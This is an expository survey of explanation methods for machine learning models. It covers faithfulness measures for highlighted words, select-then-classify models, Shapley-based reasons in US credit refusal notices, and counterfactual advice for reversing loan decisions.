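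Highlighting "brilliant" gives a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Highlighting "never" gives a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. Lower sufficiency is better, so "brilliant" is the better highlight by that measure. It is enough to produce the answer, which makes it the better choice for someone who wants to know what could have justified that answer. "Never" is better by comprehensiveness because deleting it lowers the classifier's score the most, so it is more useful to someone who wants to know which word to change.

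The same review shows why the linearity assumption can fail. Suppose that deleting only "never" lowers the probability by 0.50, from 0.95 to 0.45, and deleting only "dull" lowers it by 0.05, to 0.90, but deleting both lowers it by just 0.02, to 0.93. The effect of "never" depends on whether "dull" is present, so no single score for "never" can be right in both cases.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to seven sets of texts in which people had marked the supporting words. For methods that score every word, they calculated results using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then averaged them. The table gives their figures for film reviews. Agreement with the human highlights is measured by the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks all the marked words above all the others.

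| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with human highlights. LIME agreed with them only slightly better than random scores did, but it came first on both of the other measures. A researcher who used human highlights as the standard would have chosen the wrong method. Plausibility and faithfulness do not always conflict. When the task was to check claims against source texts, LIME led on all three measures. LIME does have an advantage on the two faithfulness measures, because both it and they are based on removing parts of the input.

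### Texts unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole reviews may never have processed a fragment such as "never" or "A cast and never dull". Critics therefore object that its confidence may fall because the fragment is strange, not because the deleted words are missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. For any one trained model, replacing the words certainly caused the change in output. They think the problem is that the model didn't learn from its training data how to handle the fragment, so its output depends on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

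One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank marker and compares the outputs. The marker never appeared in the classification training, so the explanation depends on an output that the training data did not shape, though readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

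One remedy is to delete the supposedly important words from the training texts as well, train a new model, and see how much worse it does. The new model is trained on texts with gaps, so it will not fail merely because words are missing. But this requires training many models, and the result describes the new models instead of the original one. A new model may also learn to use other words that carry the same information, which makes the deleted words look unimportant.

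Researchers can also look for less disruptive ways to remove words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced a word with the blank marker or blocked the network's access to it. Compared with the best method, setting the numbers that represent the word to zero was up to 10 points worse, and averaging over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse.

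Changing the training made a larger difference. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. The resulting models were on average only 0.7 points less accurate on whole texts, but up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

Explanations of these models often scored worse than explanations of ordinary models. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points with an ordinary model to 36 with one of these. The ordinary model's score was higher partly because text with deletions was unfamiliar to it, which made it easier to find deletions that pushed its confidence to an extreme. Scores in other comparisons that use ordinary models, including those of DeYoung and colleagues, may be inflated for the same reason.

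Hase and colleagues also tried picking highlights at random, scoring each one, and keeping the best. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Of the methods they tested, only their own more systematic search consistently beat random search. But when a program chooses a highlight for its score, that score is no longer an independent check on the highlight.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training remedy to any number of missing words. In half of each training batch, they masked a random share of the words, from none to all. To test an explanation, they masked words in the order it ranked them, recalculating the ranking after each step so that overlapping information between words did not obscure their importance. They counted an explanation as faithful only if performance fell further than when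 they masked random words.

At each step they also ran a statistical test for signs that the masked text was unfamiliar to the model. This test can detect unfamiliarity but cannot prove familiarity. Across 16 text datasets and nine ways of scoring words, the scoring methods that use masking became consistently more faithful. Developers have to train the model in this way from the start of fine-tuning, so the approach can't be used to evaluate explanations of a model already in use.

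In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found that there is still no accepted standard for measuring faithfulness.

### Models that select words before classifying

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by building models that people can understand without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for such models in 2018, especially for high-stakes decisions. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's summary, Rudin uses "explainability" to mean a plausible but possibly inaccurate reconstruction of a decision. She prefers "interpretability", which is harder to achieve because people must be able to understand how inputs relate to outputs overall. The coefficients of a linear regression, for example, show how much each input adds to the result.

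Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers must test like any other. Some researchers had described attention that way before the dispute began.

In the best-known design of this kind for text, a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. If the selector picks only "brilliant", the predictor receives no other word. DeYoung and colleagues considered such highlights faithful by construction, so they scored them only on how well they matched human highlights.

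Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how such a highlight can still mislead. Developers usually train the selector and the predictor on the same task, so the selector can learn to work out the answer and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might highlight words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor could then ignore what the words mean, while a reader would assume that their meaning decided the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*.

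To see whether real highlights contained such signals, they trained another classifier to predict a model's answers from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one select-then-classify model, it correctly predicted 69% of the answers on film reviews, against 50% by chance, and 41% on news articles in four categories, against 25%. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted words also predicted the answers better than the same counts in the full texts.

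The experiments show that the highlights carry extra information, but they don't show that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Some of the information could have a harmless cause. For instance, people who like a film may tend to give their verdict in a different part of the review than people who dislike it.

A selector can also base the answer on some words and highlight others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Its developers trained the selector to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The predictor receives only that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the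 review would make the answer positive, which a reader would not guess from the highlight.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures by distinguishing two things that readers take from an explanation. *Causal attribution* is the sequence of steps that produced the answer, and *social attribution* is the purpose that readers see behind those steps. Some readers may take a highlight for a summary, chosen before the model reached an answer, while others may take it for evidence, chosen afterwards to support one. The select-then-classify design guarantees neither, because the selector may have predicted an answer first and then selected words that lead the classifier to it. These models also tend to make more mistakes. On film reviews, one design made about 22% more errors than a similar model that used the whole text.

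In their alternative, the model classifies the whole text before a selector chooses a highlight. The model must then give the same answer when it receives only the highlighted words. The highlight cannot affect the original answer, so it cannot make the model less accurate or carry a coded message that decides the outcome. In the earlier example, "brilliant" would pass this check and "never" would fail.

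This guarantees that the highlighted words are enough to produce the model's answer, but Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that they include everything the model used. A milder version of the problem with the Iran review could therefore still occur. If the model also gives a negative answer when it sees only "disappointed", that highlight passes the check, even though the model would have called the full review positive without the word "Iran".

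### Training attributions to predict interventions

More recent work tries to build intervention support into a language model's training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model from the developer Guide Labs. They require an explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If *Δ* is the actual change in the model's score for an output word and *Δ̂* is the change that the explanation implies, then

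|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest acceptable error. They also require that training prepared the model for the kind of change in question. Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked words in texts, with anything from none to all of the words masked, so a missing word is a familiar input.

The explanations cover concepts as well as input words. The developers labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as sports or state elections. They then inserted a layer near the end of the network that splits the score for each output word *y* into contributions from the concepts:

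score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ₁(y) is the contribution of the first concept, and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Because the contributions add up, removing a concept from the sum changes the score by exactly its contribution. The effects of individual words do not add up, as with "never" and "dull", so their scores less reliably predict what happens when several words change at once.

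The drop in performance appears modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments with smaller models, the drop did not grow with scale.

Even when the sum is exact, a large remainder leaves most of the score unexplained, so the training penalises large remainders. The sum also does not show how the earlier layers computed the concepts it starts from. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

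The concept labels can be wrong too. A variable labelled "sports" might also encode information about gender. Its contribution would correctly predict how the score changes when an engineer turns the variable down, but the engineer would not know from the label that doing so also changes how the model uses gender.

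## Reasons given for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act so that a lender who refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons". The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Applicants can rarely test the lender's model themselves, so they depend heavily on the stated reasons being accurate.

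### What a notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must either state specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. A lender cannot reply only that the applicant's score was too low.

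The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, officially interprets these rules in *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the notice must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender must explain its own decision, so passing on the main factors behind a credit bureau's score is not enough.

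These rules in effect require causal accuracy. Conditional Shapley values would therefore be a risky basis for a notice, because they can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. The rules require little else. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An applicant may therefore receive an accurate list of factors and still be unable to predict how the lender would treat a different application.

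A CFPB circular (2023) says that notices explaining a refusal of credit help to prevent and identify discrimination, and tell applicants enough to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the first purpose to the debates of the 1970s, when Congress reasoned that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. The requirement deters discrimination only if the reasons are true. A lender could get harmless-looking reasons out of a biased model, so a notice cannot by itself show that a refusal was fair.

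### The law in 2026

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the withdrawal did not change the duty, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

The regulation changed in April 2026, but the notice duty stayed. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three main changes. The new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful for its discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applications and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued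 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to reverse all three changes, but the notice duty is not in dispute.

The rule still forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Shanklin and colleagues think the notice duty mainly deters this kind of discrimination. If so, the duty supports the part of the law that remains, but it was never a good way to find policies with unequal effects, because each notice covers a single refusal and these effects are only visible across many refusals.

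In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, similarly entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian customer had been unable to get a €10-a-month phone contract because of a poor automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It said that a mathematical formula would not be enough, but suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

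Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, and applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It could therefore matter most when an employee makes the decision with the help of a score. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit. The proposal did not change Article 86's date, but it would also delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so people might not be able to use the right until later.

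### Sharing out a difference in scores

To write a notice, a lender has to turn a model's output into a short list of reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a way to do this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

Their model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. The procedure uses the log-odds of default,

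f = log[p / (1 − p)]

which rise as the applicant becomes riskier. The lender picks a reference applicant whom it would approve, and splits the difference between the refused applicant's log-odds and the reference's into one contribution for each factor:

f(applicant) − f(reference) = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K

Each factor's contribution is easy to calculate if the model adds up separate effects. It is the change in log-odds from replacing the reference's value for that factor with the applicant's. The calculation is harder if factors interact, for example if high debt matters more for people with a short credit history. The effect of replacing one value then depends on which others have already been replaced.

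With two factors, Nair and colleagues measure the effect of the first factor twice and take the average. If *d* stands for the refused applicant's values and *a* for the reference's, the contribution is

E₁ = ½ {[f(d₁, d₂) − f(a₁, d₂)] + [f(d₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)]}

With more factors, they average over every order in which the factors could switch. The result is a version of the Shapley value called Baseline Shapley:

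E_k = Σ [s! (K − s − 1)! / K!] · [f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S)]

Here *S* runs over every set of factors without factor *k*, *s* is the number of factors in *S*, and f(S) is the log-odds of a mixed profile with the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *k*. A factor that the model doesn't use never changes the log-odds, so its contribution is zero. The method must run the model on 2^K profiles, just over a million for 20 factors. Nair and colleagues consider that manageable.

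They tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with ten factors and a threshold of 25%. They also combined the ten factors into five groups, because several measured nearly the same thing, and switched each group as a unit. The table gives the contributions for two refused applicants, one with a 29.4% estimated probability of default and the other with 85.8%.

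| Group of factors | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Overdue payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilisation | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

An inquiry is a lender's request for someone's credit record, and utilisation is how much of their available credit they are using. The first applicant's notice would list a short credit history and recent inquiries as the reasons. The second applicant's would start with overdue payments.

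Grouping factors can change which reasons a notice contains. When Nair and colleagues treated the second applicant's ten factors separately, the two largest contributions, 1.850 and 1.712, both came from measures of overdue payments, and credit history came third at 1.565. A notice with two reasons would have given nearly the same reason twice and left out credit history. Grouping also avoids some unrealistic profiles, such as a person with four overdue accounts who owes nothing on them.

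A lender cannot calculate a group's contribution by adding up the separate contributions of the measures in it. For the second applicant, the separate contributions of the three measures of overdue payments add up to 4.546, but the group's contribution is 4.476. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point in general terms and adds that groups can be too vague. If a group covers revolving credit, such as credit cards, a large contribution does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or their credit limit too low.

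Nair and colleagues also restricted the network so that a worse value on any of six factors, such as more overdue accounts, could never lower the estimated risk. They argue that every credit model should meet such conditions. Otherwise, a model might count a better payment record against an applicant, and an accurate notice would have to list that as a reason. The restricted network was no less accurate. On new data, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unrestricted network.

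### The choice of reference applicant

The contributions always add up to the difference in log-odds, which can make the method look more objective than it is. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that the exact total does not show that the lender chose a suitable reference.

In Nair and colleagues' example, the reference applicant had a 1.6% probability of default, far below the 25% threshold. In log-odds, the reference was at −4.117, the threshold at −1.099 and the first refused applicant at −0.876. The procedure therefore divided a difference of 3.241 into contributions, but the applicant missed approval by only 0.223. The contributions mostly explain why this person was riskier than an excellent applicant, rather than why the lender refused them.

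The choice can change the stated reasons even in a simple points system. The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose that a lender scores two factors and requires 55 points in total:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
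|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 45 |

The applicant scored 20 points lower on payment record and 5 points lower on credit history than people who barely passed, so payment record is the main reason for refusal under that comparison. Credit history becomes the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, because the applicant scored 35 points lower on it and 25 points lower on payment record. Both answers describe the scoring system correctly, and the regulation allows either.

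Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the threshold. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approved it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure permits such a reference, and they discuss using the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant. They see two drawbacks: the threshold's position among applicants is an estimate from data, and a lender may struggle to explain to customers why it compared each of them with a different reference. These drawbacks call for care in choosing a nearby reference, but they do little to justify a distant one.

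### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

The law requires accurate reasons without specifying how to measure accuracy, and researchers' measures often conflict. Shanklin and colleagues analyse this conflict by splitting each measure into three parts. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs given to the model. The *assessment rule* determines which changes in the output support the explanation. The *aggregation rule* combines the results into one number, usually by averaging them.

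*Explanation infidelity*, for example, applies to explanations that give each feature a score. Its comparisons come from changing the input by random amounts *I*. Its assessment rule takes the difference between the change that the scores *φ* predict and the actual change in the model's output *s*, and squares it. Its aggregation rule is the average:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

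Lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two deletion measures used earlier for highlighted words, each make a single comparison and assess it differently.

Shanklin and colleagues built a case in which a different explanation does best on each of these three measures. A model with four features gives an input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The deletion measures test the two features that each explanation ranks highest.

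| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it ranks last on both of the other measures because the features interact. Removing the third feature alone causes a drop of 2 points and removing the fourth alone causes a drop of 1, but removing both causes a drop of 19.

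Shanklin and colleagues think the measures share a general requirement, that an explanation's claim about the model should be correct. But in their view, this requirement does not specify any of the three parts of a measure. A bare list of features, for example, does not settle which of the two deletion measures should test it. That choice has to be based on the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reject both the conclusion that two of the measures are faulty and the conclusion that researchers mean different things by "faithfulness".

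This fits the deletion measures well, but the agreement on a general requirement comes partly from the framework, which admits only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal calculations disagrees with that requirement, and the framework excludes their test. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a view is possible and limit their conclusion to feature scores and selected features.

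They then show that Nair and colleagues' procedure has its own measure for ranking notices. Each comparison replaces a group of the refused applicant's factors with the reference's values. The assessment rule records how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the notice's reasons the group includes. The aggregation rule computes the correlation between these two numbers across the groups. If all notices have the same length and the comparisons are suitably weighted, this correlation ranks the notices exactly as the Shapley contributions do. A lender that adopts the procedure therefore also decides that "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest Shapley contributions.

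### Which correction would help most

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to question that decision. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Overdue payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. If each letter equals 1 when the applicant has that problem and 0 when they do not, the increase over the reference is

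4 · h · u + 3 · d + 2.5 · q

where *h* is the short history, *u* high utilisation, *d* overdue payments and *q* inquiries. This applicant has all four problems, so the total is 9.5.

In half of the orders that the Shapley method averages over, utilisation switches before credit history and adds nothing. In the other half it switches afterwards and adds 4, so its average contribution is 2. Credit history's average is also 2. The other two contributions are the same in every order.

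| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name overdue payments and inquiries, yet correcting either factor it omits would help the applicant more than correcting either one it names. If the applicant is 3.5 above the threshold for approval, correcting the utilisation figure alone would reverse the refusal, but correcting overdue payments or inquiries alone would not. If the lender had the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

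The Shapley ranking still has the advantage that its contributions add up to the whole difference of 9.5. The effects in the right-hand column add up to 13.5 because the column counts the joint effect twice, whereas Shapley contributions divide it between the two factors. Dividing it makes sense if a notice is meant to share out responsibility for the refusal, but less sense if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances.

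Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can leave a whole penalty out of the notice. Suppose the lender adds 4 if *either* the credit history is short *or* utilisation is high, and this applicant has both problems. Correcting one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty, so this ranking would give both factors zero. Shapley contributions would again be 2 each, since whichever factor switches first adds 4 and the other adds nothing. These are accurate as shares of the difference, but they do not provide intervention support, because an applicant with two contributions of 2 cannot tell whether correcting one factor would remove the whole effect or none of it.

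Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. A longer notice would help in their example, where four reasons would cover every factor, but real models often have many more. Even a complete list would not show the applicant that history and utilisation matter only in combination. The kind of explanation the EU Court suggested could show this if it described how changing the utilisation figure would have affected the result.

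Colorado is taking a different approach. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant whose utilisation figure was wrong could then find the error even if the refusal notice never mentioned it.

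## Advice on how to reverse a refusal

A refusal notice in the United States must give the lender's main reasons, but it need not tell the applicant what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people that information. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. They call this a *counterfactual explanation*, and ideally it describes the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Researchers use the term *algorithmic recourse* for reversing a decision by changing one's situation.

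### Finding the smallest change

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program leaves the model alone and changes the application. Let *x* be the applicant's real data, *x′* an altered version, *f(x′)* the model's output for that version and *y′* the output the applicant wants. The program solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the wanted output, *y′*, and *d* measures how far the altered data, *x′*, are from the real data. The program finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ to increase that penalty, and repeats this until the output is close enough to *y′*. The methods that train neural networks can also do this search by changing the data instead of the parameters.

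Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for feature *k* and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely. This distance also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the program found that the prediction would have been average if the student had an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. With the distance above, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and found that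 an LSAT score of 34.9 would also have made the prediction average.

For two students recorded as black, the explanation also changed their race to white. Nobody can follow that advice, but it is evidence that the network used race, which gives grounds for a complaint. The same network made the predictions for the white students, but their explanations did not mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have mattered even when an explanation leaves it out.

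Even this small network had 941 weights, and Wachter and colleagues thought that describing a model's internal workings would be of little use to most applicants and unnecessary for any of their aims. For example, someone can challenge a wrong income figure without knowing how the model came to use income. An explanation that leaves out the internal workings can still be accurate about the model, and anyone with access can check it by running the altered application to see whether the answer changes.

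### When one change causes another

This check holds every other feature constant, which a lender can easily do on a computer but an applicant usually can't do in real life. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore argue that advice needs a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which describes how changing one affects the others.

In one example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000. If salary and bank balance don't affect each other, the applicant can make up the missing $25,000 with a $25,000 raise or an extra $5,000 in the bank.

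But suppose people save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 30 cents to the balance, so the total rises by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars, and a raise of $10,000 is enough.

| Change | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| $25,000 raise, balance held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| $5,000 deposit | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
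| $10,000 raise, balance rises with salary | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The standard method recommends the deposit because it is the nearest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of that feature in the data, and by this measure the deposit takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise. Many applicants would disagree, since borrowing $5,000 from a relative may be easier than getting a raise. The example shows more convincingly that ignoring the causal link makes the recommended raise 2.5 times as large as necessary.

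Side effects can also make advice fail. Suppose the applicant gets the full $25,000 raise by moving to an expensive city, and the move reduces their balance by $6,000. Their total is $100,000 + 5 × $19,000 = $195,000, which is further from approval than before. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the features named in a counterfactual explanation generally produces the promised profile only if those features do not affect the others.

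They also compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the standard advice was in effect to wait six years. With a causal model, the advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, the standard advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of lending model and 65% more with another. Their method can never do worse than the standard one if its causal model is right, so the experiment shows only how large the gap is. The result also relies on causal relationships that they estimated by linear regression.

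Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that leaving it out amounts to assuming that the features are independent, which is itself a causal assumption. Wachter and colleagues had defended that assumption for a different purpose, which was to let people check their data for mistakes. Mistakes can reasonably be treated as independent. If a lender has recorded the wrong income, correcting it does not change the applicant's savings.

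The two positions are compatible if we distinguish changing a model's input from acting in the world. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000." Changing the income figure in the lender's file could reverse the refusal even if the applicant would still be refused after actually earning that much. The explanation would then identify a cause on the interventionist account, because changing the input changes the decision, but it would fail as advice.

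### What advice leaves out

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists four assumptions that make these explanations look more useful than they are. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. An applicant might be told they need either $5,000 more income or six more months in their job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait until they have been in the job long enough. Moving to a better-paid job may be quicker, but it can backfire by resetting their time in the job, as in the earlier salary refusal example.

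Such advice also assumes that the data can show which changes are comparable. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that person.

Lenders also tend to ignore the rest of an applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in their current job to improve a credit application.

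The last assumption, which may not hold, is that the model stays the same over time, that raising a feature such as years in a job always moves the result in the same direction, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could be refused again. Lenders also set interest rates, so an explanation of how to get a loan may describe only how to get an expensive one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could base its advice on the interest rate that earns it the most.

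The ways to fix these problems have drawbacks. To tailor its advice, a lender would have to learn about an applicant's health, family and plans, which would invade their privacy. It could instead offer many counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, but enough of them would reveal the model. The argument rests on examples, so it does not show how often advice fails for these reasons.

### Acceptance and improvement

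Another problem is that advice can get people accepted without making them any better qualified. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the outcome the model is meant to predict. For a loan, improvement would mean becoming more likely to repay.

They imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. The model relies on symptoms, so a visitor can get in by taking cough drops and still be just as infectious. This is called *gaming*, and it is possible because models learn from correlations. Symptoms are effects of infection, but they can be as useful for predicting it as its causes are. Suppressing a symptom changes the prediction but not the infection, whereas vaccination can change both.

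The two goals lead to different searches. If do(*a*) means that a person with data *x* takes action *a* and its consequences follow, the program looks for the cheapest action that satisfies one of these conditions:

acceptance: P(model accepts | x, do(a)) ≥ t

improvement: P(person qualifies | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Karimi and colleagues' method uses the acceptance condition. Its causal model covers how an applicant's features affect one another, but not how they affect the outcome.

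König and colleagues compared the approaches on four simulated datasets, where they could tell whether someone had really improved. The table compares counterfactual advice with advice that aimed for a 95% chance of improvement. The last column gives acceptance by other models with similar accuracy, refitted to the same data.

| Simulated data | Advice | Improved | Accepted by original model | Accepted by refitted models |
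|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% |
| | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| One feature is an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% |
| | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% |

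In the programming data, the counterfactual advice was always to polish one's profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Nobody who followed it became a better programmer. Causal advice that aimed at acceptance also had improvement rates of about 0%. So a causal model of the applicant's features can prevent the salary mistake without preventing gaming.

Even without gaming, only 41% improved in the first dataset. Advice aimed at acceptance can stop once the predicted chance of a good outcome passes the threshold, here 50%, so many people who follow it will still not have a good outcome. Refitted models often rejected people who had followed the advice, probably because they had only just passed the threshold.

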